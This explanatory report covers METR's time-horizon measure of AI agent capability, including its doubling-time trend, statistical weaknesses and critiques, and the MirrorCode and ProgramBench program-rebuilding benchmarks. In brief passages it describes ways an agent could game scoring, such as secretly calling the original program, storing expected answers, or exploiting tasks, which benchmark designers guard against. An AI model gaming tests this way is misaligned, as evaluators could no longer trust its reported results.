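A likely reason for the low 80% horizon is that some tasks are much harder for an agent than others of the same length, as in the kind of mixture Zhao described. Suppose GPT-5's hazard is constant within every task, but its half-life is 22 hours on half of the tasks and 35 minutes on the rest, with the same mix at every length. On 25-minute tasks, it would succeed 99% of the time on the easy half and 61% on the hard half, or 80% overall. On tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes, it would succeed 93% and 7% of the time, or 50% overall. This mixture reproduces both of GPT-5's published horizons with no change in hazard during any task.

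Many other mixtures would do the same, but METR's data do show large differences between tasks of similar length. GPT-5's horizon falls between 90 minutes and 3 hours. Among tasks that take people that long, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every run, it would get the same result on all six runs for only about 3% of tasks ($2 \times 0.5^6$). It actually did so for about two-thirds of them. For tasks at the horizon, the mixture above predicts that GPT-5 would succeed on all six runs for 32%, fail on all six for 33% and have mixed results on the rest, which is nearly the same split as METR found. A hazard that falls during a task could also explain the low 80% horizon, but it couldn't by itself explain why GPT-5 always solved some tasks and never solved others of about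 the same length.

The type of task may therefore matter more to a user than small differences in length. GPT-5's chance of success is much higher than 50% on a job that resembles the tasks it always solved, but asking for six attempts is unlikely to help with a job that resembles the tasks it never solved.

Different models also tend to do worse than expected on the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues calculated how much better or worse each model did on each task than the task's length predicted. These differences had an average correlation of 0.40 between pairs of models. Part of the explanation may be what they call messiness, which includes unclear feedback, limited resources and the need to coordinate in real time. They counted how many of 16 such features each task had. On HCAST tasks, each additional feature went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than length alone would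 predict.

Errors in the human times can also give tasks of different difficulty the same listed length. If METR lists a task at 25 minutes but most people would need 3 hours, an agent that fails it will look unreliable at short tasks. METR (2026) suggests that correcting for this kind of noise might raise 80% horizons by about 20%, though the increase could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 50%. A 20% increase would raise GPT-5's 80% horizon from 25 to 30 minutes, still well below 44 minutes.

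### What a horizon doesn't measure

A two-hour horizon describes how long people need for a task, not how long an agent can work alone. An 8-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can do an employee's work for a day, because METR's times come from people who are new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with METR's own staff on a small set of real software problems, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At those ratios, a maintainer would finish a contractor's two-hour task in about 7 to 24 minutes.

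The horizon also applies only to the kinds of task in the suite. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Many jobs involve working with other people and producing results that a program can't score.

If GPT-5's fitted curve held up to 99% success, its 99% horizon would be about 29 seconds, but METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It says measuring them accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could greatly change the result.

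### How fast horizons have grown

Release dates play no part in estimating an agent's horizon. METR uses them afterwards, when it plots the horizons of the leading models over time and fits a straight line to their logarithms:

$$\log_2 h = a + \frac{d}{D}$$

Here $d$ is a model's release date in days, $a$ sets the starting level, and $D$ is the doubling time. If $D$ is 200 days, a model released 200 days after another should have twice the horizon.

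In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 212 days, or about seven months, with a confidence interval from 171 to 249 days. Their data covered 13 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. The 80% horizon grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 213 days. The doubling time for models released in 2024 was only 104 days, which suggested that growth had sped up. This was weak evidence at the time, because one or two unusually good models can easily distort a trend based on a single year of releases.

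The evidence for a faster trend became stronger as more models came out. In August 2025, after the release of GPT-5, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. The 2024 figure is much longer than Kwa and colleagues' estimate for the same year, which shows how uncertain estimates over short periods are.

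METR recalculated the trend for Time Horizon 1.1, using new estimates for 14 models. From 2019 to late 2025, the doubling time was 196 days. For this calculation, METR kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which it hadn't tested on the new suite. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

Part of this apparent speed-up came from the change of tasks. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days. The new suite lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, from about 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. Lower horizons for old models and higher ones for new models make the trend line steeper, even though the models had not changed. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty. The new doubling time was within the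 margin of error of the old one.

By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on this suite. On 20 November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that were more open-ended.

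The newest horizons are about as long as a human work week. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, attributes this figure to The Information and lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among the models that have reached it. The article also says that the horizons of frontier models double about every 110 days.

| Estimate | Models and period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
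| March 2025 | GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 | GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, 2019 to late 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| January 2026 | Leading models from 2023 to late 2025 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| January 2026 | Leading models from 2024 to late 2025 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 | Frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra | About 110 days | 10 times |

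The November doubling time is about half the March 2025 estimate, but it falls between the two more recent estimates in Time Horizon 1.1, so it looks more like a continuation of the faster growth since 2023 or 2024 than a new acceleration. METR's original estimate was a doubling every seven months. Some news reports mistakenly say the original chart showed a doubling every four months, which is closer to the later figure for models released since 2023.

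A rough calculation suggests the new numbers are consistent with the old ones. Going from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes to a 40-hour work week takes about 2.9 doublings, or 10 to 11 months at 3.6 months per doubling. METR published its first estimate for Opus 4.5 in December 2025, 11 months before the update. The agreement isn't strong evidence, because the tasks have changed and each horizon has a wide margin of error.

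The doubling time is probably more reliable than any single horizon. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tried several ways of handling uncertainty in the human times. Some changed the horizons substantially, but none changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. An error that grew with task length could still distort the trend, for instance if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people.

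Small differences in the doubling time greatly affect forecasts. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and estimated that the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, reaching 167 hours takes about two more doublings. If the trend continues with a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would reach one month by the middle of 2027. Even at the original doubling time of seven months, it would do so in early 2028, before the start of their range.

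## Where the time-horizon measure becomes unreliable

A one-month horizon would be more than five times as long as any task METR had before November 2026, since none took people more than 30 hours. METR's measurements had already become unreliable at horizons less than half that long.

### Running out of long tasks

To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, an evaluator needs plenty of tasks on both sides of it. Suppose an agent tries ten 4-hour tasks and ten 16-hour tasks, once each, and completes eight of the 4-hour ones. With METR's logistic curve, its horizon then depends on how many of the 16-hour tasks it completes:

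| 16-hour tasks completed | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 6.8 hours |
| 2 of 10 | 8 hours |
| 3 of 10 | 9.5 hours |
| 5 of 10 | 16 hours |
| 6 of 10 | 28 hours |
| 7 of 10 | 141 hours |

In the first three rows, the horizon falls between the two groups of tasks, and one more success adds only an hour or two. In the last two rows, the evaluator must extend the curve past the longest tasks, where it is so flat that one more success makes the horizon five times as long. With eight successes, the curve would be level, so the agent would have no 50% horizon.

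A task suite is saturated when an agent can do most of its hardest tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 brought METR's suite close to this point in February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software tasks in the suite that should take people more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. The top of the interval is more than twice the length of the longest task because METR had too few failures on long tasks to rule out a much higher horizon.

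Only three weeks earlier, METR (2026) had roughly doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, which gave much tighter intervals for the models of the time. Running an agent more often on the same tasks is less useful than adding tasks, because a seventh attempt often has the same result as the first six. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI attempted a task several times, all its attempts had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts had been independent.

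On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with its warning about horizons above 16 hours.

### Choices in the analysis

When the data leave the horizon so loosely fixed, small decisions about the analysis matter more. Until March 2026, METR's fit contained a mistake of this kind. The fit should have maximised $L$, the weighted log-likelihood of the agent's results, but it maximised

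$$10L - b^2$$

where $b$ is the steepness of the curve. The extra term, a common technique called regularization, made every curve slightly too flat. For a strong agent, most of the tasks are shorter than its horizon, so the data hold the left side of the curve in place and a flatter curve takes longer to fall to 50%. METR's March 2026 note on modelling choices reports that removing the term lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Earlier models changed less.

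Failures on very easy tasks have a similar effect. With $b = 1$, an agent with a 12-hour horizon should fail a one-minute task only about once in 720 attempts. If it fails one attempt in fifty, perhaps because it misreads the instructions, the curve can fit that rate only if $b$ drops to about 0.6. METR tested how much this mattered by counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only added successes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

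METR also tried eleven other ways of fitting the results, including the Weibull curve and a logistic curve capped at 99.5% success. Across the reasonable fits, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2.

The choice of tasks can matter even more. METR has published some of its tasks, including all five RE-Bench problems in the current suite. When it excluded the published tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done so well on RE-Bench. It succeeded on every attempt at one of those problems, which Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the published tasks, and METR thinks the scores were probably legitimate. If so, almost five hours of the model's horizon came from a few tasks that happened to suit it.

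### Errors in the human times

Human completion times are uncertain too, and METR's confidence intervals don't account for that uncertainty. In its note, METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length. For tasks with no recorded human time, METR relies on estimated times, and it puts 80% of those within a factor of 4.

These errors probably make the longest tasks look longer than they are. A task listed at 24 hours might take 8 hours or 72, but METR has many more tasks of around 8 hours than of around 72, so the listing is more likely to be an overestimate. To estimate the effect, METR added noise to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The result suggested that the 50% horizons of the best models should be about 30% lower, but METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to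 a 60% reduction.

Leaving out failed human attempts makes the estimated time horizons shorter. When ErnestScribbler took them into account in a November 2026 reanalysis, the estimates rose by 28 to 47%.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Removing the mistaken regularization | Up to 20% lower for recent models |
| Using another reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
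| Leaving out published tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for other models |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Correcting for noise in human times | About 30% lower for the best models, possibly 0–60% |
| Counting failed human attempts | 28–47% higher |

These effects overlap, so adding them up would be a mistake. In March, METR thought most reasonable changes would lower the 50% horizons of recent models but leave them within their confidence intervals. It thought the choice of tasks was the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of 2 in each direction.

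ErnestScribbler also separated random errors in the human times from errors that all the tasks share. Random errors partly cancel across more than 200 tasks, and including them widened the confidence intervals by only 14%. Shared errors don't cancel, so if the people METR timed were all unusually fast or slow, by about as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. A 12-hour horizon could really be about 5 hours or about 28 hours.

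### Equal steps in time, unequal steps in difficulty

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AIs with item-response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together. In their model, the chance $p_{ij}$ that AI $j$ solves task $i$ depends on the AI's ability $\alpha_j$ and the task's difficulty $\theta_i$:

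$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \alpha_j - \beta\theta_i$$

The constant $\beta$ is the same for every AI. A task that many AIs fail gets a high difficulty $\theta_i$, whatever its listed length. Nguyen and Fithian plotted difficulty against human time. METR's method assumes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and most of the plot was close to one. Between 2 and 30 minutes, however, the line was nearly flat, so a 20-minute task was hardly any harder for the AIs than a 3-minute one.

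Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. This most affects models from around the time of GPT-4, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of them, the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new methods gave nearly the same estimates.

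Part of the reason may be that reading instructions and working out how to submit add minutes to a short task without making it much harder for an agent. METR staff watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time on these activities in tasks of 5 to 15 minutes.

### Why the trend is firmer than the level

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't change the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler's variations barely changed it either. But such an error still affects forecasts of when agents will reach a particular horizon. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it would shift the forecast date by a little over four months if horizons double every 110 days.

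The doubling time does change if the error grows with task length. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the error probably does grow. METR mostly timed experienced people working outside their speciality. A specialist might save far more time on a long task than on a short one. If a specialist needs an hour for a task listed at 1 hour, but only 4 hours for one listed at 16, listed time doubles four times while specialist time doubles only twice. If that ratio held throughout, a doubling time of 131 days would become 262 days.

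Growth would still be exponential in that case, but slower. The bias could instead make growth look too slow if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

The trend also doesn't depend entirely on the conversion into human time. Nguyen and Fithian plotted the AIs' abilities, $\alpha_j$, without converting them into hours. After rescaling, the abilities matched METR's horizons almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$), more closely than the horizons from their own model did. The chart therefore seems to be a good record of how fast agents have improved on METR's tasks, even where "4 minutes" or "15 minutes" poorly describes what they could do.

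### Longer tasks and what they mean

METR added tasks in November 2026 to fix saturation. With more tasks above 16 hours, the best agents should fail often enough for METR to estimate the task length at which their success rate falls to 50%. But Newsroom America describes the new tasks as "estimated" to take people far longer than the original ones, which suggests that METR did not time people on all of them. If the new estimates are about as accurate as the old ones, a task listed at 40 hours could easily take anywhere from 10 to 160 hours. Averaging over many tasks would reduce the error, unless the people making the estimates tended to err in the same direction.

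The new tasks are also more open-ended, so a change in an agent's horizon between the old suite and the new one could partly reflect the change in the kind of work. Nguyen and Fithian had warned a month earlier that, for tasks longer than a day, difficulty might not keep rising steadily with the time humans need. It could level off again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, or rise steeply. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in the title of their November update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

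Cotra questions whether task length means much beyond a few weeks. Two people can't usefully share the job of fixing one failing test. An 8-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, is easier to split, but the parts keep affecting one another. A month-long project often goes better when a team divides it up. Cotra suspects that many very long software projects are collections of tasks that each take a few weeks.

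If every large project could be split into small, separate tasks, an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size. Some copies would plan and divide up the work while others carried it out, and a longer time horizon would add little. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on a large project benefit from understanding the whole of it. Dividing a six-month project so that nobody needed that understanding might take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring a task by the calendar time a large team would need, which would count only the work that people can't do in parallel.

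Cotra's forecasts also show how hard it is to measure agents' abilities once a suite is saturated. In January 2026, Cotra expected the longest horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. In March, after seeing the Opus 4.6 results, Cotra raised the guess to more than 100 hours. The figure reported in November was about a work week, near the top of the January range and well below the March guess, though it came from a different set of tasks.

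### Whether the tasks resemble real work

Witkin's main objection is that METR is measuring the wrong thing, which better statistics can't fix. Witkin starts with five differences between METR's tasks and real work, all of which Kwa and colleagues had listed themselves. A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with other agents. It rarely has to be careful with a limited resource, and a single mistake is rarely disastrous. Its surroundings usually stay the same unless it changes them, so the tasks provide little evidence of how it would cope with changes during the work.

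Kwa and colleagues turned such differences into 16 messiness features and used them to score every task that takes people at least a minute. On the messier half, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin argues that this should have been METR's headline result, because those tasks are closer to software engineers' actual work.

The 30% figure dates from early 2025, so it is out of date as a measure of agents' abilities. It also depends on the length of the messier tasks, not just their messiness. Kwa and colleagues found that models had improved at similar rates on the messier and less messy halves of the tasks. Messiness seems to lower performance without slowing improvement, at least within METR's suite. But even the messiest of these tasks had to be scorable by a program, so the result is weak evidence about work that no program can score.

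Witkin also criticises how METR timed people. It recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks, and ended up with about three successful times per task. It also paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so they could earn more by working slowly. Both criticisms have some merit. But METR's bonuses rewarded speed, and someone who could start another task at the same rate would gain nothing by working slowly. A small group of people who know METR staff is a poor sample of humans in general, though ErnestScribbler's results suggest this affects the level of the time horizon more than its trend.

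Models may also have seen the answers in training. Witkin matched 35 families of HCAST tasks to METR's descriptions of them. Eleven had public solutions, and in another ten the tasks themselves were public. When METR excluded its published tasks, most models' horizons barely changed, which is partly reassuring. But METR counted only 28 of its 157 HCAST tasks as public, a much smaller share than in Witkin's count, so its test may not have excluded every task whose solution is online.

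On its page about time horizons, METR concedes much of the argument in Witkin's article. It says its tasks are much "cleaner" than real economically valuable work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. METR still defends the measure as a way to track progress on a defined kind of task.

That narrower claim holds up better than Witkin's conclusion that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark. Nguyen and Fithian found that the time humans take strongly predicts difficulty for agents across METR's software tasks, apart from the flat stretch. But they assumed that the tasks were representative, which Witkin disputes. They also cite evidence that the relationship is weaker elsewhere. METR found only a low correlation between human time and AI success in video understanding, and Mertens and colleagues found the same across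 a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

Extending METR's trend to ordinary office work is risky. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from other benchmark scores with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

### Tasks that need judgment

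In its November 2026 update, METR also tested agents on work that a program can't easily score. Developers can train models on coding and mathematics by rewarding answers that a program confirms are correct. This is much harder for work such as choosing a research direction, where success may be difficult to define or take months to confirm. Progress on METR's older tasks might therefore overstate progress on such work, which AI research also requires.

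Newsroom America reports that in one of the new tasks, models had to design evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. The test is demanding because the designer has to work out what is worth measuring and how a measurement could mislead, and because the judges design evaluations for a living.

METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal's article says that no model cleared the bar on work that needs judgment, which doesn't fit METR's wording for Opus 5.5. If the bar is lower than producing a design METR would use, the rating is compatible with the finding that no design was useful.

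In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This task may be Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a test of conceptual reasoning that uses a dataset of rated arguments. METR (2026) used that test in September when it evaluated Opus 5.5 before release. Scoring arguments is easier to test than designing evaluations, because a model's scores can be compared with existing ratings. But the ratings are human judgments, so a model that disagrees with them is not necessarily wrong.

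METR can't estimate a doubling time from either task. Moving from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is progress, but the labels don't show how large the step was or whether the next one will take as long. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to verify.

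## What rebuilding whole programs reveals

Tasks that take people weeks are usually hard to score, but rebuilding existing software is an exception. The evaluator gives the agent a finished program and asks for a new one that behaves the same way. For any input, the correct output is whatever the original prints, so nobody has to write an answer key or judge the result.

The agent still has to design the whole program, because it sees only the original program's output and has no outline to follow. In a bug-fixing task, the existing code determines most of the structure, such as how to store the data and where each function belongs. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier tests of writing software from scratch mostly provided this structure too. Commit0, for example, took 54 Python libraries, erased the contents of their functions and had models fill them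 in.

Two benchmarks from 2026 test replication on a large scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, developed MirrorCode with METR, and a team from Meta, Stanford and Harvard built ProgramBench. The benchmarks' first results seemed to contradict each other. Agents rebuilt most of the programs in MirrorCode, but no agent fully rebuilt any program in ProgramBench.

### A MirrorCode task from start to finish

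One of the programs in MirrorCode is gotree, a toolkit for working with phylogenetic trees, which are diagrams of how species are related. It has more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of Go code. According to Epoch AI, the agent gets the program's documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. It has no internet access, so it can't look up the original source code or download other people's code to build on. The task also specifies which programming language to use.

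The agent might start by running one gotree command on a tree of three species and comparing the output with the documentation. It can run gotree on any input, as often as it likes. It then writes its own version, using ordinary tools for editing files and running commands. Another tool runs the new program on the visible tests and scores it without ending the session, so the agent can fix failures and retest until it decides to submit.

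The scaffold uses compaction, but losing a detail probably matters less here than in the email-deletion experiment, because the agent still has the documentation and the original program. If it loses its record of how gotree prints a branch length, it can run gotree again.

After the agent submits its code, the scoring software copies it to a separate environment that doesn't contain the original program, so a submission that secretly runs gotree will fail. The software then runs all the tests, from hundreds to thousands depending on the program. The output must match the original's exactly, including error messages, so even one extra space fails a test. On average, the agent has never seen 34% of these tests. If it could see them all, it could store the expected answers in a table instead of writing a working program. Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if every test passes.

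### The gotree result

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The engineer's work would cost between $4,000 and $68,000, assuming 40-hour weeks and the $50 to $100 an hour that METR paid the people it timed.

The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only on an unusual case in a rarely used command for changing date annotations. Epoch AI calls this near-perfect, but under its own rule the task remains unsolved.

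The human time is a rough estimate of 2 to 17 weeks. Even the lower end, 80 hours, is twice the work-week horizon that Faisal reported for the best models in November 2026, and Opus 4.7 is an older model. But the two results may be compatible. Spread evenly over gotree's 40 commands, the estimate comes to 2 to 17 hours per command, and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February. The commands presumably share code for reading and writing trees, so they aren't entirely separate jobs. Still, gotree seems easier to divide up than METR's typical long task, debugging a complex system, and the agent can see from the visible tests which parts still need work.

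### Budgets and results

Many software benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 per attempt, according to Epoch AI. A $10 limit would have stopped Opus 4.7 at 4% of what it spent on gotree, and the evaluator would have learned almost nothing about whether the model could complete the task.

For most programs in the MirrorCode paper, Epoch AI allowed a billion tokens per attempt, about 30 times the larger of the two token budgets METR tried with Opus 4.5. It set no time limit. One attempt at one of the largest programs ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600.

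Even a billion tokens may not always be enough to rebuild a program. The preliminary *MirrorCode* results (Rein, 2026), announced in April, covered four programs, including Apple's configuration language pkl, which has about 61,000 lines of code. Opus 4.6 failed to rebuild pkl within a billion tokens, which cost about $550. Opus 4.7 later succeeded, but the change of model makes it hard to say how much the budget mattered.

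Epoch AI announced the full benchmark in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) in June. Its 25 programs range from small Unix utilities to interpreters and cryptography tools. Clark (2026) quotes the main results in *Import AI 466*. For 17 of the programs, at least one attempt passed every test, and for another four, the best attempt passed more than 99% of the tests. The agents struggled most with ruff, which checks and formats Python code, and also did badly on a mathematics package and an email authentication library.

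Those figures count the best attempt by any model, so a single model's solve rate is lower. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports 56% for Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. All the models reliably rebuilt small programs such as uuid, but none solved any program in the largest size group. Epoch AI thinks the best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

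Better models sometimes cost more to run and sometimes less. GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5 on the same tasks, while Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1.

### What one failed test costs

A rule that requires every test to pass is very strict when there are thousands of tests. If the tests are independent, the formula $p^n$ applies again, with tests in place of steps. For gotree's 2,001 tests, a 50% chance of passing them all requires

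$$p = 0.5^{1/2001} \approx 0.99965$$

or about 99.965% per test. At 99.9% per test, the chance of a perfect score is only 13.5%. At 99%, it is about one in 540 million.

Real tests are not independent, because many of them run the same code. If the agent's program rounds branch lengths incorrectly, every test that prints a branch length may fail, and one repair may fix them all. Suppose gotree's tests fell into 40 groups, one per command, and all the tests in a group passed or failed together. A 50% chance of a perfect score would then require

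$$p = 0.5^{1/40} \approx 0.983$$

for each group, which is far less demanding than 99.965%.

The visible tests also help, because the agent can keep working until it passes all of them. If gotree has the average share of hidden tests, about 680 of its tests are hidden. Even if those were independent, the agent would need a 99.90% chance of passing each one to have an even chance of passing them all. In practice its odds should be better, because fixing the program to pass visible tests will often make it pass hidden ones too.

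A solve rate can hide how close an agent came to rebuilding a program. The Decoder reports that models usually passed at least 90% of the tests on programs they failed to rebuild. On a program with 2,000 tests, a 90% pass rate still leaves 200 failures, which could come from one faulty function or from several missing commands.

### ProgramBench

ProgramBench has 200 programs, ranging from small command-line tools to the video processor FFmpeg and the database SQLite. To prepare each task, Yang and colleagues had an agent compile the original program and then write tests, with access to the source code, the documentation and any tests the developers had written. The agent tracked which lines of the original its tests had run and wrote more tests to reach the others. A separate step removed the source code, leaving the documentation and a program that can be run but not read.

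The tests cover 80% of a program's lines on average, compared with 57% for the developers' own tests. The benchmark has 248,853 tests in total, with a median of 770 per program. The agent sees none of these tests and has no internet access, but it can write in any language. It must finish within 1,000 steps and six hours.

None of the nine models tested when *ProgramBench* launched in May 2026 solved any task. Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. For a program with 770 tests, a model can reach that threshold and still fail up to about 38. The first full solution came soon after launch. On the 11 May leaderboard, GPT-5.5 at its "xhigh" setting had solved one program (0.5% of the tasks) and passed at least 95% of the tests on 27 programs (13.5%).

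In the four models Yang and colleagues examined most closely, between 22.6% and 34.1% of actions went into running or inspecting the original program. Claude models kept going back to it as they wrote. GPT-5.4 did nearly all its work in the first 30 turns and usually wrote almost its whole program in one of those turns. It never modified an existing file in 39.5% of its runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 18.3 modifications per run.

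The agents' solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests had medians of 3 code files and 1,173 lines, compared with 15 files and 3,068 lines for the originals. Agents often put most or all of the program into a single file, and wrote fewer, longer functions than the human developers. Some of their programs may be shorter because they lack features, since they could still fail up to a quarter of the tests. The choice of language probably also contributes, because the originals were nearly all in Rust, Go, C or C++, while the agents used Python, which usually needs fewer lines, in 36% of all runs.

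### Why the scores differ so much

The same model, Opus 4.7, scored 56% on MirrorCode and zero on ProgramBench.

| | MirrorCode paper | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25 | 200 |
| Tests visible to the agent | About two-thirds | None |
| Limit per attempt | Usually 1 billion tokens, no time limit | 1,000 steps and 6 hours |
| Origin of the tests | Original test suites, real data and AI-assisted generation | An agent with access to the source code, reusing existing tests where possible |
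| Opus 4.7, every test passed | 56% | 0% |

Program size only partly explains why models fail on ProgramBench. Some of its programs are very large, and models did worst on complex ones such as FFmpeg. But the median program has 8,635 lines, about half as many as gotree, and the smallest has 212. *SpecFirst* (2026) lists 28 of the ProgramBench tasks as easy, 143 as medium and 29 as hard. When ProgramBench launched, no model had solved any of them, including the easy ones.

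Line counts are also a crude guide to difficulty. MirrorCode's qsv_select only selects and reorders columns in a table, yet Clark lists it at 87,000 lines, more than pkl.

The time and step limits don't directly explain much either. Agents chose to submit in 98.1% of ProgramBench runs. The six-hour limit ended the other 1.9%, and only one run reached 1,000 steps. Opus 4.7's runs cost an average of $3.81 per program, while gotree cost about 66 times as much. Yang and colleagues conclude that the limits did not hold the models back, and raising them would probably have changed little by itself.

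In ProgramBench, an agent has to think of its own inputs, run both programs and compare the results. Once its own checks pass, it has little evidence that anything is wrong, which may be why the agents stopped so early. A MirrorCode agent can see that, say, 30 tests still fail, so it has an obvious reason to continue.

Yang and colleagues argue that the hidden tests are fair because the agent could run the same commands on the original program and see the right output, but it first has to think of those commands. A program with 20 on-off options has more than a million combinations, and an agent can try only a few. The agent that wrote the hidden tests could read the source code and see, for example, that the program treats an empty file as a special case. MirrorCode's visible tests at least show what kinds of input matter.

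For these reasons, the visible tests are probably the largest cause of the gap. The evidence is indirect because the two benchmarks differ in many ways. A much better check would be to show ProgramBench agents two-thirds of the tests and keep everything else the same.

Test quality is another possible cause, because under an all-or-nothing rule a single bad test can make a task impossible. Yang and colleagues checked all 200 tasks for unfair tests that used undocumented options or depended on details of a particular implementation, such as how it rounds numbers, and found none.

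Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* is a newer set of 50 tasks based on the same idea, but built and checked differently. Vetto had audited the original dataset and found recurring problems with repeated tests, poorly prepared environments, opportunities to cheat and unfairness. For the new set, five leading models write tests in up to 15 separate attempts per program, and Vetto then removes tests that check the same behaviour. Some AI reviewers look for flawed tests and leaks of the original code, while others try to exploit the task. Other agents then fix the problems the reviewers find. People handle unclear cases and make the final decision on each task.

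Removing repeated tests makes partial scores more meaningful, while removing an unfair test can turn a failure into a success. Suppose a program has 100 tests and an agent's version fails 10 of them, all because of one mistake in how it prints dates. It scores 90%. If Vetto merges those 10 tests into one, the same version passes 90 of 91 and scores 99%, but it still fails the task. Vetto says it isn't simply trying to make the benchmark harder.

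### Whether the agents remembered the code

Models have probably seen many of these programs during training, because the originals are open source. A model that could recall gotree's code would have a much easier job than one that had to work out its behaviour.

Epoch AI screened its programs for signs of memorization. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no signs of it and failed to rebuild some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorization did not dominate the results but may have contributed to them.

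The successes are stronger evidence than the failures, which are harder to interpret. A model is most likely to have memorized famous programs, and these are often large and complicated, so memory could have helped a great deal even when the model failed to finish. Most methods for detecting memorized code look for matching text, so they can miss a model that has learned how a program works and writes the same logic in different words.

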